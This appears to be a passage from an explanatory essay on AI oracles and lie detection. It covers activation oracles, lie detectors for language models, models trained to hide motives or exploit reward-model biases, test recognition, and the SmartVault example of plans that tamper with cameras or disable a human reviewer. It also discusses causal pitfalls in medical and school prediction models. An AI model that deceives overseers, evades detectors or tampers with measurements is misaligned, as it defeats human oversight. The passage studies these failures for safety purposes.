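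One simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. In a version of the secret-word test where the oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time, this rule accepted an answer in 19.4 per cent of cases, and 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. The rule filters out random guesses, but it would not catch an evaluation simulator, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

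Activation oracles also need training questions with known answers, which is the limitation that gives rise to the evaluation simulator in the first place. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a training signal that does without them. One copy of a model turns an activation h into a description z, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average error

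‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Nobody has to know what the activation means, because the original is available for comparison.

A description can support a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. One description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Deleting true statements from the descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual statement was true. The researchers therefore put more trust in themes that recur across several descriptions than in any single detail.

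Their hardest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was close to a deliberately built evaluation simulator. It had been trained on documents describing a fictitious study of biases in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour without seeing the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new method and less than 3 per cent of the time without it.

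### Detecting lies

A lie detector has an easier task than an activation oracle because it only has to judge whether an answer contradicts what the model represents as true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors for the UK AI Security Institute. They first instructed 31 models to lie about trivia questions they answered correctly under neutral instructions. The detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

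The researchers then trained 13 models to hide information without any instruction in the prompt. One kind treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It uses the feminine "allée" when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but replies that it has no information when the user asks directly about their gender.

Cooney and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the medians for three of the detectors:

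| What the detector uses | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector was another AI model that read the reasoning the suspect model wrote before answering. It scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the test was biased in its favour because the researchers, to be sure that the models were lying, had kept only cases in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

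Hopkins and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained detectors on some kinds of lie and tested them on others. Fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 models raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but they reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. A detector trained on one form of feigned inability worked on another, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize features of each setting.

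By contrast, Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without special training when the researchers simply asked it about lies. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. A capable model can often judge a transcript by checking the statements against its own knowledge, without any insight into how the answers were produced. That works for trivia but would not work for an oracle that knows more than any available judge.

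Developers might also use a lie detector during training and penalise the lies it catches. Researchers at FAR.AI found that this can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on how many lies the detector catches and how training proceeds.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful alongside other checks, but cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes, such as being 95 per cent sure that it does not believe it has a particular goal. Published successes can also be fragile. When the researchers corrected an error in the code for a well-known earlier detector, the share of lies it caught fell from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

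### Questions without an answer key

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden fact because they had chosen the secret word, planted the motive or looked up the censored history. They could therefore count how often a method succeeded. Researchers can't do this for the facts that ELK concerns, because no person knows them.

Testing a lie detector also requires evidence of what the model believes, and gathering that evidence is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. They surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green may now represent it as green, or may have learned to produce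 the sentence without representing anything about the sky, so a detector that finds no lie in such a model could be right.

Cooney and colleagues tested their own models on tasks that require the hidden belief but do not ask about it, such as the French translation. The models trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption in 60 per cent of these cases with one base model and 78 per cent with the other. This is better evidence than a model's denial alone, but the test still requires researchers to know which belief to look for.

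Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is taking a test. They could not compare their measure with what the model actually believes, which nobody can observe, so they checked whether it changed in the expected direction. Signs of recognition were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Adjusting the model's activations towards recognising a test also made these signs more common, and adjusting them away from it made the signs rarer.

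Checks of this kind can show that a measure responds to a belief, but not how often the measure is wrong. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure found fewer signs of recognition than the model had openly written down. A weather service could similarly check whether an oracle's estimates of rain in a valley with no gauge rise when the wind and radar suggest a storm. An evaluation simulator would also pass this check, because the staff would expect more rain too.

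## Choosing plans by what the oracle predicts we will observe

Even if an oracle predicts every observation correctly, has no goals and manipulates nobody, its users can get a bad outcome by acting on its predictions. This can happen when they compare plans by what the oracle predicts they will observe, because the plan whose predicted observations look best may be one that interferes with the instruments they use to observe.

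### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other devices that a computer can operate) that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but does not know how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled robber. A computer therefore chooses the plan, which is a long sequence of commands to the actuators, in three steps:

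1. A predictor takes the camera's recent footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that plan.
2. People rate how good the predicted footage looks. A second model learns to imitate their ratings, so that the computer can rate far more footage than people have time to watch.
3. A search program tries many plans, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

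The predictor is an oracle, since it only answers questions about footage. People rate the footage because many of the plans are too complicated for them to follow. The whole procedure amounts to the rule

a* = argmax over a of E[V(o) | a],

where a is a plan, o is the observation (here, the footage) and V(o) is its rating. E[V(o) | a] is the average rating to expect if the vault carries out plan a, and "argmax" means the plan for which that average is highest.

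The owner cares about the diamond, not the footage. Let s be the state of the world, including where the diamond is, and U(s) its value to the owner. The owner would rather choose the plan with the highest E[U(s) | a], but nobody can rate s directly. The two rules can come apart because a plan can improve the expected rating in two ways:

E[V(o) | a] = P(safe | a) · E[V(o) | safe, a] + P(gone | a) · E[V(o) | gone, a].

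The rule favors plans that stop the robber, because they make "safe" more probable. But it also favors plans that replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the lens, because they make the footage look good even when the diamond is gone.

A more accurate predictor can make this worse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) explains that a good predictor of camera footage has to model the camera as well as the room, and anything else that could affect the camera. It would therefore predict that a screen in front of the lens would produce perfect footage, which gives a reason to choose a plan that puts one there, whereas a crude predictor might miss this. The paper gives the example of always choosing the action predicted to lead to the most happy people, which could produce people who only look happy on camera.

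Sensor tampering can happen without anyone touching the sensor. The flood plan that sent water through the streets kept it away from the gauge at the bridge, but the gauge itself still worked perfectly.

### How the risk grows with the search

This example uses invented figures to show how the risk depends on the number of plans the owner considers. Among random plans, one in 100 protects the diamond, and the oracle gives each such plan a 0.95 probability of producing footage that shows the diamond. One in 100,000 tampers with the camera and loses the diamond, and the oracle gives each of these a probability of 0.999. Every other plan leaves an empty pedestal on camera. All these predictions are correct, and without tampering the camera shows the diamond only when the diamond is there.

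The owner draws k plans at random and carries out the one with the highest probability. If the draw includes a tampering plan, the owner will choose it, because 0.999 is more than 0.95. Each plan has a 0.99999 chance of not being a tampering plan, so the chance of choosing one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^k.

| Plans considered (k) | Chance of choosing a tampering plan | Chance that the camera shows the diamond | Chance that the diamond is safe |
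|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 95% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 98% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | under 0.01% |

Searching more plans helps at first, because a sample of 100 often contains none that protects the diamond. As the search grows from 1,000 to 100,000 plans, the chance of good footage rises slightly while the chance of a safe diamond falls from 94 to 35 per cent, even though the oracle is equally accurate in every row.

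The result depends on tampering plans scoring higher than protective ones. If tampering plans scored 0.94, the owner would choose one only when the sample contained no protective plan, which almost never happens with 1,000 plans or more. There is some reason to expect tampering plans to score higher, because a protective plan has to defeat a robber whose behaviour is uncertain, whereas a plan that controls the picture produces the same footage whatever the robber does. But the result would also change if one plan in a million protected the diamond with a probability of 0.9999, because a large enough search would find that plan and the owner would choose it over tampering. More search is dangerous only if the highest-ranked plans are bad, which depends on the vault, the camera and the available actions.

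Real search programs rarely draw plans at random. Christiano and colleagues use exhaustive search to keep the example simple, but mention methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the branches of a plan that look promising. Such a program could find a one-in-100,000 plan in far fewer than 100,000 attempts.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, had earlier argued that the problem would remain even if people could inspect an entire predicted future instead of just a camera image.

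Armstrong first imagines a malicious superintelligence that its operators have confined and somehow forced to be honest. They ask it to design possible futures and the steps to reach each one. They can examine a future as closely as they like, and they carry out the steps if they approve. The AI can do harm only through its choice of which futures to present, so it would design one that its inspectors find irresistible and hide suffering where they will not find it. Armstrong calls this a siren world. The AI could probably create one because a whole future is far more complicated than the questions, impressions and summary statistics that people would use to judge it.

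He then removes the AI from the scenario. A siren world is a possible future whether or not anyone designs it, so a search through all possible futures for the one that best passes inspection may find it.

One objection is that there may be many more good futures than siren worlds, because making people happy may be easier than making them miserable and disguising it. Armstrong accepts that this may be true, but replies that the highest-scoring futures would still be ones optimised to pass inspection. Everything in these "marketing worlds" serves to impress the inspector, though they need not hide anything terrible. He gives the example of two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a known test of happiness, one with a population of happy people who live as they please and the other with puppets who can display any emotion on command. The one with the puppets has the advantage,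 because happy people don't constantly display their happiness.

The SmartVault example has the same structure. Protective plans are 1,000 times as common as tampering plans, but a search of 100,000 plans usually ends in tampering because the owner picks the highest-scoring plan rather than a typical good one.

Armstrong concluded that people should limit their searches. His argument gives good grounds for distrusting the best-looking of all possible futures, but he does not estimate how far a search can go before higher scores start to mean worse futures. Before that point, better-looking futures are better. Nobody can search every possible future, and a realistic search might never get that far.

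### Tampering and the optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan with the highest score can disappoint people even without any tampering. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to be worth less than they estimated. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero.

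The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who believes the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

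*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote a related paper in 2007, stresses that the "curse" is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad choice. If a flood officer compares 30 plans using noisy damage estimates and picks the one that looks best, the damage will probably exceed the forecast. The plan may still have been the best choice given the information available.

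Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what people knew about such options beforehand. In the simplest case, the true values of the options vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ². The corrected value of an estimate V is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (V − m).

If the two variances are equal, the correction moves each estimate halfway to the mean. When every option has the same error variance, the correction removes the expected disappointment without changing which option ranks first.

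Tampering is different because the oracle's prediction is correct. The oracle gives the tampering plan a 0.999 probability of good footage, and the camera does show the diamond 999 times in 1,000, so the owner has almost no disappointing footage to learn from. Better data would reduce the optimizer's curse by making the flood officer's estimates less noisy, but it would not make the owner less likely to choose tampering.

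A Bayesian owner could avoid plans that tamper with the camera if they knew how often plans with each score lose the diamond. In the invented example, a plan that scores 0.95 has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the diamond safe, and one that scores 0.999 has no chance. An owner who knew this would reject the higher-scoring plan. But to learn these rates, the owner would have to know which past plans had tampered with the camera, and the footage does not show that.

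Mathematical work on Goodhart's law covers both cases. The law is usually summarised as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the model

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal, M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M. At that point, selecting harder on the measure makes the outcome worse.

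*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. That assumption fails in the SmartVault, where the same plan both loses the diamond and makes the footage look good.

There is less experimental evidence about tampering than about ordinary failures of measurement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined what happens when developers optimise a language model's answers against an imperfect learned grader. For example, the grader can learn to reward length because longer answers tend to be more informative, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The researchers did not expect their results to cover active manipulation of the grader, because their models were too weak to attempt it. They also warned that their scaling laws might break down for models capable of such manipulation.

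### Who does the searching

The selection rule does not specify who or what compares the plans. The flood officer compared a few by hand. Colleagues had proposed them to prevent flooding, and probably know roughly how each one is supposed to work. A search program that combines thousands of pump and sluice settings is not limited to plans chosen this way, so it may try settings that nobody would have suggested.

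Many small searches can add up to a large one. If 1,000 vault owners each try 100 plans from the invented example and then all copy the plan with the best footage, together they have searched 100,000 plans. An owner acting alone would have a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a tampering plan, but the plan they all copy has a 63 per cent chance of being one.

The officer could also ask the oracle, "Which plan will give the lowest reading at the bridge?" The oracle then has to search for that plan within its own computation. The officer sees only the resulting plan, not how many others the oracle considered or why they did worse. The answer can be truthful and still recommend sending the water through the streets, because that plan does give the lowest reading.

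*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post from an online discussion of AI safety, argues that the hard part of a plan is choosing it, no matter who carries it out. According to the post, if someone asked an honest and interpretable oracle for a plan to cure cancer, the plan would probably involve gaining power or resources in ways that people would object to. Specifying everything that people value takes far more information than specifying a plan that pursues a goal effectively, so most effective plans will leave out some of what people value.

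This is an untested intuition about what most plans are like. It applies best to an oracle that selects from a very wide range of plans by how well they achieve one result. Hubinger and colleagues agree that planning directly with a predictor would probably require some access to its knowledge of facts that the cameras do not show. But they point out that predictors have other uses, and much of their work concerns uses that might be safe without such access.

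### The Tool AI exchange

Those who favour oracles can answer that the user still decides whether to carry out a plan. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action would probably lead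 to and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky acknowledged that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first. But he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps involves choosing what to display in order to maximise something.

In the SmartVault, the quantity to maximise is the rating of the footage. A tool would rank the tampering plan first and leave the owner to carry it out, so the owner's safety depends on what the summary includes. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, illustrates his idea with an AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and returns two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A user can easily choose between these because the first plan's description states what is wrong with it. The vault's owner has a harder choice if a plan's description is 10,000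 actuator commands and a picture of a diamond.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. In the discussion below it, Karnofsky proposed a more exact test case based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about the plan's effects on whatever concerned the user, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry it out by other means.

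Yudkowsky replied that a user who asks about a plan's effects wants to know the effects they care about, so someone or something has to decide which effects those are.

He gave the example of two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, only one of which destroys her music collection. If the AI does not know that music is valuable, it may describe both plans in the same way. It might also recommend a way to free up computer storage without mentioning that the method overwrites everyone's music. A rule that it must report all changes to files would catch this, but it would then be unclear whether the AI should also report changes to its own internal files. Every action has a vast number of consequences, so a report that included everything that could matter would be too long to read, and any shorter report relies on a judgement about what people value. In *Dreams of Friendliness*,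 Yudkowsky had already asked whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its users do, and so warn them before they lost something they valued.

This objection applies even if the tool isn't trying to deceive anyone. It also applies beyond cameras, since an honest summary can omit a harm because nobody specified it as a harm. The objection is weaker when users know what they are worried about. The vault's owner can ask specifically about the diamond and the camera, and then needs a truthful answer but not a complete theory of human values.

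Yudkowsky also objected that AIXI's goal is a function of its own sense data. Its designers could make it optimise any feature of that data, but "We can’t get it to optimize a quality of the external universe." In the SmartVault's terms, they can give it V(o) but not U(s). He regarded getting from V(o) to U(s) as an unsolved problem even for a simple goal in a very simple simulated world, such as making gliders (small moving patterns) in the Game of Life.

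Karnofsky responded that ordinary software often overcomes such difficulties. Google Maps also has limited inputs, and its calculations would mean little to a user who saw them. Yet it makes useful predictions about the world and displays them as a route that people can understand. Yudkowsky thought the comparison unhelpful because Google Maps is so much simpler than a human brain. He pointed to the winning entry in a Netflix contest for recommending films. It combined 107 algorithms, and its recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it made those recommendations.

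Google Maps shows that software with limited inputs can help people achieve things in the outside world. Drivers soon find out whether they have reached the right address, so its developers can find and correct mistakes. Google Maps also chooses only among roads, none of which can change the driver's clock to make the journey look shorter. The SmartVault has neither safeguard, because a theft can stay hidden and some of the available plans affect the camera. Karnofsky's case is therefore strongest for tools that choose from a narrow range of actions with results that people can check.

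### More sensors, closer review and refusal

The owner could install more sensors, such as several cameras that watch one another. Suppose, in the invented example, that only one tampering plan in 100 would also fool a second camera. The chance of choosing a plan that fools every camera from 100,000 candidates would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, and the owner would have to search 10 million plans to bring it back to 63 per cent. If each new camera helped as much, a few more would protect against any search the owner could run.

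But if the cameras all send their pictures to the same recorder, a plan that falsifies the recording defeats every camera, and adding another does not help. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. A person who visits the vault and writes a report is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case they describe, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

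*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. The paper introduces four text datasets for testing detection methods. They include examples that overseers understand well enough to rule out tampering, and others in which tampering sometimes happens but overseers do not know when. A detector has to determine whether the outcome is really good when every measurement looks good. Roger and colleagues saw considerable room for improvement in the detection methods. Researchers can use the datasets to compare detectors, but the datasets do not show how often a real-world search would find a plan that fools every sensor.

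More attentive reviewers might notice signs of tampering in the predicted footage, such as an odd shadow where someone has placed a screen. This helps if such signs are hard to avoid. But if the search program uses the reviewers' ratings, it will choose a plan without the shadow. Armstrong makes the same point about inspecting futures. If people use a summary, then an automated check, then a brief inspection, the search favours futures that pass all three.

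A separate review after the search gives better evidence, because the search has not selected plans for passing it. The benefit shrinks if the owner keeps going down the list until the reviewers approve a plan, because the search then selects for their approval too. The owner could instead ask the oracle whether the footage shows what is really in the room, but this relies on truthful answers, which training may fail to produce.

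The owner could also refuse any plan that nobody understands. Reviewers would then judge what a plan does as well as how its footage looks, so they could see that step 40 puts a screen in front of the lens. This is a much stronger safeguard than examining the footage more closely, but it rules out every plan too complicated for people to follow, including some that might protect the diamond best.

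Christiano and colleagues worry that some people would not accept this tradeoff. If choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results turns out to be very effective, people will have strong incentives to build systems that do it, and someone may use one despite the risk. Karnofsky had considered a similar worry about people racing to deploy agents. He thought anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the appropriate response was security measures to stop them.

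Competition could favour less careful firms even when their plans fail. Suppose one security firm uses only plans that its staff understand, and its cameras show the diamond 90 per cent of the time. A rival searches 100,000 plans from the invented example and carries out the one with the best predicted footage. Its cameras show the diamond 98 per cent of the time, although the diamond is safe only 35 per cent of the time. Customers who compare the two firms by their footage will choose the rival.

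## When an accurate forecast misleads the person who acts on it

Even if an oracle correctly forecasts the outcome people care about, a decision-maker can use its answer to choose the worse action. A correct answer about what usually happens when people take an action can be a bad guide to what would happen if the decision-maker took it.

### Seeing an action and taking it

Suppose a crew closes the town's flood barrier on some nights and leaves it open on others. These invented records cover 1,000 stormy nights:

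| | Barrier closed | Barrier open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe storm | 64 floods in 160 nights (40%) | 32 floods in 40 nights (80%) |
| Mild storm | 2 floods in 40 nights (5%) | 76 floods in 760 nights (10%) |
| All nights | 66 floods in 200 nights (33%) | 108 floods in 800 nights (13.5%) |

The flood officer asks the oracle how likely a flood is on a night when the barrier is closed, and it answers 33 per cent. For a night when the barrier is open, it answers 13.5 per cent. Both answers are correct, and they will stay correct as long as the crew keeps deciding when to close the barrier in the same way. But an officer who concludes that the barrier should stay open will cause more floods, because closing it halves the risk in both severe and milder storms. Floods are more likely on nights when the barrier is closed only because the crew closes it mostly in severe storms.

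Statisticians write P(flood | closed) for the probability of a flood given that the barrier is seen to be closed, and P(flood | do(closed)) for the probability if somebody closes it regardless of the weather. If z is the type of storm, then

P(flood | closed) = Σ P(z | closed) · P(flood | closed, z)

P(flood | do(closed)) = Σ P(z) · P(flood | closed, z),

where each sum runs over severe and mild storms. The formulas differ only in how they weight the storms. Four in five nights with a closed barrier had a severe storm, so the first gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. Only one night in five had a severe storm overall, so the second gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. For an open barrier, the corresponding figures are 13.5 and 24 per cent. The first pair of probabilities favours leaving the barrier open, and the second favours closing it.

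The second formula gives the right answer here only if nothing except the type of storm affects both the crew's choice and the chance of a flood. If the crew also closes the barrier when the upstream dam looks weak, the calculation has to include the state of the dam.

The problem disappears if the oracle has information about whatever influenced the crew. When it has data showing that tonight's storm is severe, it forecasts a 40 per cent chance of a flood with the barrier closed and 80 per cent with it open, so the officer closes it. The earlier forecast was misleading because the crew's action was evidence about the weather that the oracle had not otherwise taken into account.

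### Observation conditionals

Hubinger and colleagues describe how an accurate forecast can also mislead people who ask a predictor hypothetical questions. In what they call an observation conditional, the user supplies an observation, and the predictor infers which hidden states of the world would most probably have produced it, then forecasts what else those states would lead to. The user can specify that a camera shows a diamond but cannot directly specify that the diamond is there, so the predictor has to allow for tampering with the camera.

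These inferences can run backwards in time. If somebody discovers buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday.

The predictor may infer a cause that the user never had in mind. In one example, a predictor observes the paper's first author, Evan Hubinger, moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little information about him, it might infer that he is going home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, so a predictor with more information might infer that there had been an earthquake, which even a very good predictor would be unlikely to have foreseen. A user who only wanted to know how Hubinger's research would go in another city could then get a less useful forecast from the better-informed predictor, because it would describe his research after an earthquake had hit his home.

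The flood officer could make the same mistake by telling the oracle that the whole town evacuated at six o'clock and asking how high the river will be at midnight. If the town has evacuated only when the dam was about to fail, the oracle will forecast a disaster. The officer might take this as a reason to evacuate, although the oracle would make the same forecast on a calm evening.

The less likely an observation is, the stranger the explanation a predictor may infer for it. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a predictor for a document, written today, that fully solves the problem of making AI safe. Such a document is so improbable that the predictor might infer that it was a joke, or that a malign superintelligence wrote it to trick people. The user can rule out some explanations by adding observations, for example that the document did not appear on 1 April and that experts published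 detailed analyses of it. The predictor might also infer a harmless explanation, such as a world in which safety research is further along.

In a small trial, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early language model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued by explaining that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at one or only a prediction of what a report with that title would contain.

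### Patients who survived because doctors were worried

A project in the mid-1990s used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

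The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The system had estimated their risk of death under the usual treatment, P(death | asthma), while doctors needed their risk if sent home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

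Testing the system on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test would also have received intensive care. The researchers noticed it because they could read the rule and knew that asthma is dangerous. Their neural networks ranked patients by risk more accurately than logistic regression, a simpler statistical method (AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 on one dataset), but the project chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one number. They could probably have repaired the neural networks too, but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

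Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 of these patients. It learned the same pattern for asthma, and also assigned a lower risk of death to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

The hospitals never used the neural networks to decide whom to admit, so the harm the networks would have done can't be measured from this case. It is also hard to tell from the records how asthma patients would have fared at home, because so few went without hospital care. The evidence that they would have been in danger comes from medical knowledge.

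### How a harmful model can stay accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual checks can miss such a mistake even after a hospital begins to act on the forecasts.

The paper's main example is a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. Researchers use records from when every patient received radiotherapy to predict six-month survival from a tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the formal version of the example slow-growing ones do not respond at all. The hospital therefore stops treating the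 patients who benefit and continues treating those who get only the side effects.

Some invented figures illustrate what happens to the model's accuracy. Each group has 100 patients. AUROC here is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
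|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients with fast-growing tumours lower for expected survival. When their treatment is withdrawn, twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's score improves because the gap in survival between these patients and the others widens.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people. Calibration measures whether about 40 per cent of the patients with a 40 per cent forecast survive. In the table, checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model forecast 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent of those patients now survive. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital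 starts using it only if each group's treatment stays the same or the change has no effect on the outcome. In either case, the model has made no difference to survival.

A model can therefore become less accurate because it is helping patients. If it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors start giving them effective treatment, fewer of them have heart attacks, and the model's forecasts look worse. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might drop this model and keep the one for radiotherapy. According to the paper, American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance.

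These results come from mathematics and simulation, without patient data. The theorems cover a model that uses one yes-or-no feature in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In the simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects, which suggests the problem doesn't need unusual conditions. How often it occurs in real hospitals is unknown.

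Retraining on new records can make matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a form of life support for failing lungs, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. The model predicts a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital denies ECMO to such patients, more of them die, and the retrained model lowers the prediction to zero. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the records cannot show this because none of them receives it.

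*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Such patients would provide some evidence about the treatment. But doctors may have chosen them for reasons missing from the records, just as the crew chose which nights to close the barrier.

### Predicting who will drop out of school

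An accurate forecast can also do little good. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using data on about 215,000 students whose outcomes were known.

The system ranked students well (AUROC 0.80), although it understated their chances. About 97 per cent of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk.

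The system assigned labels by cutoff, so Perdomo and colleagues could estimate whether the labels helped by comparing students on either side. Students just below the cutoff for the high-risk label received it, while those just above were labelled moderate-risk. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label. Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Receiving the moderate-risk label instead of the low-risk one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far below the cutoff, who might have benefited more.

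Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of a similar system, which covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the trial's researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

One possible explanation is that schools did not know what to do with the forecasts or lacked the resources to act on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did in response. A teacher could therefore learn that a student would probably drop out but not whether tutoring or counselling would change that, and nobody could use the state's data to find out later.

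Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state didn't need individual forecasts to choose which students to help. Using only information about schools and districts, it could have picked a group at least as suitable for extra help. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of all dropouts in the state.

### Whether the people at highest risk benefit most
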